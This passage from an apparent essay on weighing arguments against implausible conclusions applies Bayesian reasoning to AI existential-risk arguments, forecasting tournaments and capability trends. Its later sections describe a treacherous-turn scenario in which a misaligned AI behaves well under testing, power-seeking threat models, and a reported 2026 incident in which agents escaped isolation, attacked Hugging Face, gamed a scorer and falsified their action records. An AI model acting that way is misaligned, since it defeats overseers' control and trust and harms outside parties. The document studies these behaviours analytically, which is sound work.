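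Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) tested intuition more directly in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*. They described 27 findings to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology and asked which had replicated. With only a description of each study, participants were right 59 per cent of the time, which is better than chance. When they also learned how strong the original evidence was, they were right 67 per cent of the time. Plausibility alone was therefore a useful guide, but people judged more accurately when they could also consider the evidence.

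Experts do somewhat better. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects in which researchers bet on the results of replications in the social and behavioural sciences. The market prices correctly predicted 73 per cent of 103 outcomes. The bettors could also consider sample sizes and statistical results, so this figure does not measure only their judgments of plausibility.

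All of these studies concern human behaviour, which everyone has observed all their lives. Intuition may do worse on subjects where nobody has comparable experience, such as the inside of a star or the earth over a billion years. The studies also test whether people can predict the result of a repeated experiment. There is no experiment to repeat when the claim is that something will happen for the first time, and the closest substitute is the record of earlier forecasts on the subject, such as those about AI.

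### How scientists rate unwelcome evidence

In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) asked whether scientists judge a study by its result. In one experiment, he gave research reports to advanced science students. In another, he surveyed practising scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups rated reports that agreed with their beliefs as better than reports that disagreed, and students with stronger beliefs showed a larger effect.

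Some of this apparent prejudice can be reasonable, because a report leaves out a great deal about how a study went. Nobody could have learned from OPERA's first paper that a cable was loose, but the incredible result was a good reason to suspect a fault of that kind. In Bovens and Hartmann's model of source reliability, too, an improbable assertion usually lowers trust in its source. Koehler found that a Bayesian could defend the pattern in his results, although he also gave reasons against judging scientific work this way.

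Readers can see some features of a study fully in the report. If it explains how the researchers randomly assigned people to groups, a reader can judge the procedure without knowing the result. Koehler found that beliefs had less influence on ratings of specific features like this than on general ratings, such as overall quality. This is roughly what we should expect if scientists were using the result to guess at what they could not see, but we should also expect it if they were biased and the bias had more influence on their answers to vague questions.

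Judging a study by its result carries a further danger in peer review. If all the reviewers doubt extrasensory perception and give low ratings to studies that support it because of that result, journals will publish mostly studies that find no effect. A reader who sees only these studies might treat them as fresh evidence and become more confident that extrasensory perception doesn't exist, although her evidence partly reflects what the reviewers already believed. Reviewers can avoid this by reporting faults in the methods separately from how surprising they find the result.

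Koehler's experiments show that people who disagree about a conclusion also tend to disagree about the quality of the evidence for it. An opponent's low rating of the evidence is therefore a weak reason to think it faulty, unless she can say what the fault is. The experiments cannot show whose beliefs about extrasensory perception were correct.

### Calling a valid argument invalid

Consider this argument:

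1. No nutritional things are inexpensive.
2. Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive.
3. Therefore some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.

It is valid, because the inexpensive tablets in the second premise cannot be nutritional if the first premise is true. But many people find the conclusion hard to believe. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, gave participants arguments of this kind and asked whether the conclusions followed. Participants accepted them at these rates:

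| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Participants rejected 44 per cent of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and accepted 71 per cent of the invalid arguments whose conclusions they believed. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for this influence of belief on judgments of validity.

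Participants also seemed to reason better about conclusions they disbelieved. The difference between how often they accepted valid and invalid arguments was 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable and 18 points when it was believable. Many psychologists concluded that disbelief makes people check an argument more carefully.

Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) disputed this in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*. The difference between two acceptance rates depends partly on how ready a person is to say "valid". Someone who accepts almost every believable conclusion will show little difference between the two rates, even if she can tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Dube and colleagues used confidence ratings to separate this readiness from that ability, and concluded that belief affected only readiness. Trippas and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993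 participants in *Characterizing Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning* and confirmed that believability has no general effect on the ability, though it does seem to affect it in some people.

This weakens one defence of letting the conclusion influence how one treats an argument. Kelly's Cebes examined Socrates' argument more closely because he disbelieved in immortal souls, and found a word used in two senses. Disbelief can have that effect, but in these experiments it mostly made people more willing to call an argument invalid, whether or not it was.

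Evans and colleagues report that people are better at setting aside their beliefs when an experimenter tells them to assume the premises. Even among university students, however, only those of higher cognitive ability could do this, and without the instruction they showed as much belief bias as everyone else. Evans and colleagues think that people normally and easily reason from their actual beliefs, while reasoning from assumptions takes effort. If they are right, a participant who rejects the vitamin argument may have answered whether she believes the conclusion, which the experimenter did not ask.

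A scientist who gives a surprising study a lower rating is using the result as evidence about facts she cannot see, such as the state of a cable. A participant judging the vitamin argument needs no such evidence, because the argument's validity depends only on its form, not on whether vitamin tablets are nutritional. The form is the same as in "No birds are mammals; some pets are mammals; therefore some pets are not birds".

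Disbelief in the conclusion does count against the premises, and the first premise is plainly false, since plenty of nutritional food is cheap. A participant who calls the argument invalid loses this reason to doubt the premises, and could go on believing that nothing nutritional is inexpensive.

An argument's conclusion can be evidence about whether the argument is valid when a person cannot check the steps herself. If a student knows that the premises of a 50-page proof are true and its conclusion is false, she can be certain without reading the proof that it contains an invalid step.

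## Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe

Several philosophers and AI researchers have argued that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Many people find this conclusion hard to believe. They are in much the same position as the villager listening to the engineer, because the premises are empirical and nobody can yet observe whether the conclusion is true.

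### Six premises about power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigns probabilities to the six premises of an argument about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Power is useful for almost any goal, so a misaligned APS system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might try to take power from humans.

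All six premises are about what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that it and all earlier premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
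| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The final product is his estimate of about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10 per cent. Such a rise does not require a dramatic change of mind, since adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises gives about 12 per cent.

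His main doubts are about premises 3 and 5. He expects developers to find it very hard to build an APS system that would never seek power in unintended ways, because they select systems for how they behave without directly controlling or understanding their goals. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it will actually meet, and he thinks this might not be so hard. On premise 5, he expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of humanity.

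Because each figure already takes account of the earlier premises, he can multiply them without assuming that the premises are independent.

### Small differences and many steps

When an argument has six steps, small disagreements about each can lead to a large disagreement about the result. If every step has the same probability, 0.46 gives a product of about 1 per cent, 0.61 gives 5 per cent and 0.89 gives 50 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for his own premises, the product ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent. Even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

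He warns that people find it hard to imagine really learning that the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the premises as less closely connected than they are. In the extreme case, they would use the last column of the table at every step instead of the middle one, and the product would be less than 3 in 100,000.

The result can also depend on how many premises an author chooses to list. If someone won't give any premise more than 90 per cent, the product can be at most 73 per cent with three premises, 53 per cent with six and 28 per cent with twelve. But a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

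He also mentions two general doubts. His argument describes "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are usually wrong. And he discusses the subject mostly with people who already worry about it. He says he tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, so a reader who starts from his 5 per cent and lowers it because such visions are usually wrong would be counting that doubt twice.

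### Why the product is a floor

As with any valid argument, the probability that all the premises are true is only a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, because a catastrophe could also happen if some premise is false. Carlsmith suggests, for example, that someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or that systems lacking one of the three APS properties might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

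His estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to gain power for themselves, and everything that might happen after 2070. The total risk from AI is therefore at least the 5 per cent he gets by multiplying his six probabilities, unless those probabilities are too high, in which case it may be lower.

### Ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with an argument that has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They consider the next few thousand years. If humanity survives, at least one of the premises must be false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

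- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They think this puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising stories about its destruction. They also argue that each survival story faces difficulties. A lasting ban, for example, would need the agreement of countries that could each gain by breaking it. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, since even small risks add up over thousands of years.

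Humanity perishes only if all four stories fail. The probability that all four fail is the product of the probabilities that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows the chance of success that various imaginary people assign to each story, and the resulting risk.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
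| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Fan of alignment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Fan of a cultural plateau | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

The pessimist's figure is more than 6,000 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by only a factor of nine on each story. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's confidence is unjustified and the risk is at least 5 per cent. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 per cent can keep the risk below 5 per cent only by giving humanity at least a 75 per cent chance of surviving extremely powerful AI. The arithmetic is correct, but whether 75 per cent is too optimistic depends on how good their objections to the alignment and oversight stories are.

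Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's objections to alignment are weak. They expect the goals of AI systems to conflict with human goals. Svarc replies that conflict need not lead to destruction, since countries have long-term goals that conflict with those of many people, and this alone is no reason to think that countries will destroy humanity. They also expect AI systems to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Svarc replies that a father needs some power and money to look after his children, but more is not always better for him. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that countries deter one another because they are roughly comparable in strength, and that humans may be unable to deter AI systems far more powerful than themselves. Both sides are arguing about the evidence for a premise, without relying on how believable the conclusion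 is.

The philosopher Dung objects that the four stories may not cover every way to survive. For example, many extremely powerful AI systems, some of them misaligned and beyond human control, might keep one another from taking over. The original paper counts this as a kind of oversight, but Dung replies that it is at best an unusual kind, and that the paper's arguments against oversight do not directly apply to it. Adding a fifth story called "anything else" would not help much, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of.

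Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper limit on the risk, because they may overlook ways to survive, and that arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower limit, because they may overlook routes to catastrophe. He recommends using both. If a reader accepted both Carlsmith's 5 per cent and the strong optimist's view of survival, and counted the same outcomes as catastrophes in each, her lower limit would be about 500 times her upper limit, so at least one of her estimates would have to be wrong.

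Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are happy to add a fifth story in which AI systems restrain one another, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to listing the reasons why a friend might miss a party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be strange if he stayed away for some other reason. This comparison is too favourable to them, because people have been to many parties and know why guests miss them, but nobody has lived alongside extremely powerful AI. Even in the much more familiar situation of the electricity meter, the tenant overlooked the possibility of a replacement meter.

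### Rejecting the conclusion

Critics often respond to the conclusion instead of the premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview with Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute. She called the claim that AI systems could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She added that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The second remark is more useful because it identifies a premise she rejects, which other people can investigate.

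Swoboda and colleagues also discuss the popular complaint that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation. Even if the complaint is justified, it gives no reason to think a catastrophe is less likely.

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, develops the objection from implausibility more carefully. He targets the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs "correspondingly extraordinary evidence". He argues that people should have very low credence in it until its defenders give many excellent reasons for it, not just a few suggestive considerations or a demonstration that such growth is possible.

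He has made a similar demand about the Time of Perils view, which some people use to argue that reducing the risk of extinction now would have enormous long-run benefits. He thinks anyone who gives a substantial probability to a strong, initially implausible claim should support it with extensive argument. Choosing a modest-sounding number, such as 1 per cent, does not meet this demand.

How extraordinary the evidence must be depends on the claim's prior probability. Raising that probability to 10 per cent takes a Bayes factor of 11 if the prior is 1 per cent, and about 110,000 if it is one in a million. The demand for extraordinary evidence can be reasonable, but it does not establish how improbable the claim was to begin with.

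### Criticising the growth premises

Most of Thorstad's paper does not depend on this demand. He also gives direct reasons to doubt that AI systems could keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate. These would count against the hypothesis even for a reader with no opinion about how plausible it is.

One reason is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. For decades, engineers doubled the number of components they could fit on a computer chip about every two years. But the productivity of their research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, so the industry had to spend vastly more on research to keep up that pace. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing AI research would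 face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject, whoever studies it.

Another reason is that one slow component can hold back a whole process. If a program spends a tenth of its time on something that nobody can speed up, improving the rest can't make it more than ten times as fast. Thorstad also warns against extending a trend too far. A 1960 model fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed.

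Someone who rejects the singularity hypothesis still has to assess Carlsmith's argument, because the hypothesis is not one of its six premises. An APS system only has to outperform the best humans at certain important tasks, and Carlsmith says he relies less than some other writers on very rapid self-improvement. If Thorstad is right, premise 5 becomes less probable, because slower progress would give people more time to correct mistakes, but the other premises could still be about as probable as before.

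### Whose assumptions are strong?

In response to the demand for extensive argument, the philosopher Richard Chappell says that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible at the outset. He finds some of the sceptic's assumptions extremely strong. For example, he takes his opponent to assume that humans could not possibly settle other star systems within the next two thousand years, and he cannot imagine being so sure about the limits of technology even a few centuries from now. He thinks neither side may treat its priors as correct by default and leave all the arguing to the other. He also points out that people may call an event implausible and still think it likely enough to insure against, as they do with house fires.

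Chappell is right that assigning a very low probability can be a strong claim. To give Carlsmith's six premises a joint probability of one in a million, a reader would have to put each of them at about 10 per cent on average, assuming the earlier ones were true. She would need a reason to doubt each premise that strongly.

But this does not mean that every imaginable disaster deserves a serious probability, since people can invent disasters without limit. Someone who wants others to take a particular one seriously has to give reasons for it, as Carlsmith does for each premise. A sceptic then has to say what is wrong with those reasons, and can no longer object that Carlsmith merely made up a number.

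### A reader who starts at 1 per cent

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, then goes through Carlsmith's premises one at a time and agrees with all his estimates. Her credences are now incoherent, because the premises have a joint probability of 5.1 per cent and imply a conclusion to which she gives only 1 per cent. To stay at 1 per cent, she must lower her estimate for at least one premise. The table shows how far each estimate would have to fall if she lowered only that one, and how far each would fall if she lowered all six in the same proportion.

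| Premise | Original estimate | If only this premise changes | If all six change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 13% | 49% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 16% | 61% |
| 3. Much harder to build safe ones | 40% | 8% | 30% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13% | 49% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 8% | 30% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 18% | 72% |

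Even these reductions leave no probability for a catastrophe that happens some other way. If she blames premise 5 alone, she must believe that humanity would still have a 92 per cent chance of keeping control in the end after misaligned AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. This may be true, but she needs evidence about how people would respond to such systems and how well the response would work.

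Lowering the probability of each of the six premises by about a quarter seems more modest. She would then need a reason to think that Carlsmith overestimated every one. A bias shared by the people he talks to could have caused this, but he says he has already tried to correct for it, so she would have to argue that he did not correct enough.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy differed about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. In Carlsmith's argument, these questions bear mainly on premises 1 and 5, so a reader might begin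 with those. The study covers only what guests on one podcast said, and other critics may dispute different premises.

### Where the 1 per cent came from

The reader should also ask how she arrived at 1 per cent. She may have formed this opinion before thinking about any of the premises, perhaps because she had always assumed that AI systems would be simple tools with no plans of their own. In that case, her 1 per cent applies only if some premise is false, just as the villager's 0.02 applied only to a dam without a crack. If she accepts Carlsmith's estimates, her credence in a catastrophe should be 0.051 + 0.949 × 0.01, or about 6 per cent.

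To get back from 6 per cent to 1 per cent, she needs independent evidence that is about six times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The fact that no earlier technology has destroyed humanity is probably only weak evidence. Earlier technologies did not make plans or seek power, so this record would probably look the same whether or not the premises are true. The dam's years without a crack were weak evidence for a similar reason.

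People's success in limiting dangerous technologies is more relevant, because it could help them control APS systems too. Carlsmith mentions that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have expected in 1950, and that people have avoided human cloning. However, he discusses this record when considering how well people would correct AI failures. A reader who accepts his estimates cannot use it again to lower the probability of catastrophe, unless she thinks he gave it too little weight.

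She may instead have reached 1 per cent by working through the premises. If so, she must have given some of them lower probabilities than Carlsmith did, and she should be able to say which. Her estimate follows from those judgments, so it gives her no further reason to doubt the premises.

### A reader who starts at 20 per cent

A second reader starts with a 20 per cent credence in catastrophe and also accepts all of Carlsmith's estimates. His credences are coherent, because the 5.1 per cent those estimates imply is only a lower bound on the risk. But the six premises account for only about a quarter of his 20 per cent. The rest must come from cases where at least one premise is false, so he must put the probability of catastrophe in those cases at about 16 per cent.

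The second reader also has to explain why his figure is higher than the premises require, just as the first reader has to explain why hers is lower than they allow. Carlsmith says he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of his premises were false. The second reader could point to other dangers, such as people using AI to build weapons. Or he could decide that Carlsmith's estimates are too low. An average of about 76 per cent for each step would give 20 per cent.

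The two readers would respond very differently to more convincing premises. Suppose both give each step a probability of 0.89, so that all six premises have a joint probability of about 0.5. Suppose also that each reader's opinion of the conclusion rests on independent evidence, and that they have not yet noticed that the premises imply it. The earlier formulas then give these results:

| Initial credence in a catastrophe | Premises together, before | Premises together, after | Catastrophe, after |
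|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 17% | 33% |

The first reader can reject the argument, although she should now think a catastrophe twice as likely as before. The second also concludes that some premise is probably false, but he has to take a one in three chance of catastrophe seriously. They agreed about every premise, so they can settle their disagreement only by comparing the evidence for their initial estimates of 1 per cent and 20 per cent.

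Few people would treat these premises as independent of the conclusion, since they come close to describing it. This hardly matters for the first reader. Her credence was 50 per cent in the premises and 1 per cent in a catastrophe, so she could not coherently have given a catastrophe more than a 2 per cent chance if the premises were true. She should end up at about 2 per cent whatever connection she had seen between them. The second reader could end up anywhere between about 29 and 40 per cent, depending on that connection.

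### When good behaviour is not reassuring

Testing AI systems may not provide independent evidence of whether they are dangerous. Developers could keep a system in a closed environment, watch how it behaves in many realistic situations, and release it only if it never tries to do harm. But in *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that an intelligent system with harmful goals would realise that people were testing it. It could behave well until it was too powerful for anyone to stop, and then make what he calls a "treacherous turn".

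Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's argument about AI risk to a move in the debate about God and evil. Some atheists argue that much suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a perfectly good God would not allow it. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to infer that suffering has no purpose because it seems to have none. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't infer that a system is safe because it seems safe. Danaher argues that this could either reduce the case for AI risk to absurdity or give people a further reason to worry. If no test could ever reassure anyone, people might conclude that such sweeping doubt must be mistaken, or that nobody should build these systems. He is a sympathetic critic who thinks legitimate concerns about AI can survive his argument.

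Suppose a tester gives a 0.4 chance that a system is misaligned, and thinks that an aligned system would always pass her test. If a misaligned system would pass half the time, a pass should lower her credence in misalignment to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25. If a misaligned system would always pass, her credence should stay at 0.4. A pass would then not be evidence of either safety or danger, and the 0.4 would still need other support.

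She also cannot treat every result as a reason for more concern. If a failed test would raise her credence in misalignment, a pass must lower it, because her present credence is an average of the credences she would have after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. Someone breaks this rule if he regards bad behaviour as proof of misalignment and good behaviour as a sign of deception. He comes close to breaking it if he says that weak systems behave well only because they cannot yet seek power, and strong ones only because they are hiding their goals. No system's good behaviour could then count against his premise.

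Carlsmith does not protect his premises in this way. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and describes deception as fairly specific behaviour. A system would have to care about being deployed, have enough to gain from it, and avoid being caught by people looking for deception. These doubts partly explain why he gives premise 3 only 40 per cent. On his approach, the value of a passed test depends on how often misaligned systems pass. Researchers could try to measure this by deliberately training misaligned systems and testing them, though the result would be less informative about much more capable systems.

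## Forecasts and evidence on the disputed AI premises

Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent can each accuse the other of choosing a number to suit a conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute has studied such disagreements by collecting estimates from both sides, having them argue at length, and comparing their short-run predictions with what happened.

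### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated various risks to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains why it chose these two groups. The experts know the subjects, and the superforecasters have good records over short periods. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives their estimates for AI in more detail. The medians for 2100 were:

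| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Neither group is clearly more reliable on this question. People who already worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its risks, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next few months or years, which do not involve events like extinction.

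These figures are also not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5 per cent. His estimate covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, so someone could accept both it and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction without contradiction.

### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned participants were all experts on the subject, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. They discussed each other's reasons and looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The peer-reviewed account is Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

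The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. The concerned group's final estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

The two groups moved so little partly because their main disagreement was not about the next few years. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that answering it would narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. When it asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the groups' forecasts were much closer, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned. The sceptics therefore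 found it credible that AI could do humanity terrible harm, but not that it would cause an existential catastrophe this century. Someone defending a low prior for such a catastrophe needs evidence about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

### Underestimating AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The next table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The last column shows the ratio between the two probabilities.

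| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying them gives about 65, but that assumes the four results were independent, which they were not, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them. A reader who initially trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts more about AI capabilities, but by a factor closer to 4 than to 65.

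Whether this should also make her trust the experts more about extinction is a separate question. The capability premise can explain a forecaster's low estimate of catastrophe only if the forecaster doubted that AI would become very capable. In 2026 superforecasters had little doubt about this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100. The definition required AI to outperform strong professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

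Suppose a superforecaster puts the chance of AGI at 80 per cent and the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38 per cent. Even if AI could cause extinction only after AGI arrived, proof that AGI was coming would raise her extinction estimate only to about 0.48 per cent (0.38 divided by 0.8), far below the experts' 3 per cent. Her low estimate depends on what she expects to happen after AGI arrives, and an AI's score on a mathematics test is little evidence of that.

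The forecasters who made these errors expected too much progress in climate technology. For example, they predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. This suggests that they didn't have a general habit of expecting too little change, which could have affected her later judgments too. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The forecasting record so far therefore gives little reason to prefer either side's estimate of extinction risk.

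Forecasters have since done better on AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared a survey's predictions for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for a very hard set of mathematics problems was 40 per cent, and the best score was 40.7 per cent. Forecasts were 12.6 percentage points too low for ordinary computer tasks and about 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test. The survey still tended to underestimate AI, but by much less than the tournament did.

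### How capable AI systems have become

Carlsmith's first premise is that APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks a related measure called the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. The tasks are mainly in software. METR's figure was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview three years later. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, puts the horizon's recent doubling time at roughly four months.

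METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so it would not necessarily be able to replace a person for two working days. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in spring 2026, the longest horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was about 1.5 hours. METR's tasks also do not cover much of what Carlsmith's premise is about, such as military strategy.

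The panel's median expert predicted that the 80 per cent horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters, who are usually more sceptical, expected faster progress than the experts, predicting 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028. Both forecasts for 2026 imply some slowing, because a horizon that kept doubling every four months would grow from 1.5 to about 6 hours in eight months.

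If the premise is true and such systems are possible by 2070, fast progress by 2026 is quite likely, though it could have come later. If the premise is false, AI must run into an obstacle in the next few decades, but it could have made the same gains first. Someone might reasonably give the gains a probability of 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The Bayes factor is then 3, which raises Carlsmith's probability for the premise from 65 per cent to about 85 per cent. He chose 65 per cent in 2021, before any of these measurements, so the update does not count them twice.

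### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It used many agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no person had told them to. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task but joined in anyway.

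The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score on the test. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some also learned to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it examined.

This is better evidence than most reports about AI behaviour. METR's investigators worked on site at OpenAI for six days, read the agents' reasoning, and took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had no motive to invent an embarrassing failure. However, the investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

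The incident bears very differently on two claims. The first is that capable AI systems will sometimes break through barriers to gain access that helps them with a task, even though nobody wants them to. The incident would have been very unlikely if this were false, so the Bayes factor is very large and the claim should no longer be in dispute.

The other, much stronger claim is Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to several causes that developers might be able to fix. During training, the company had accidentally rewarded an increasing amount of elaborate cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed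 with one another.

A sceptic can reply that OpenAI now knows what to correct, and a worried reader can reply that the company rewarded this kind of cheating without noticing, despite having already put considerable effort into finding it. Both replies have some force. An incident like this by 2026 might have a probability of 0.6 if the premise is true and perhaps 0.3 if it is false, since even a manageable technology has accidents while engineers are learning to use it. That gives a Bayes factor of 2, which raises Carlsmith's 40 per cent to about 57.

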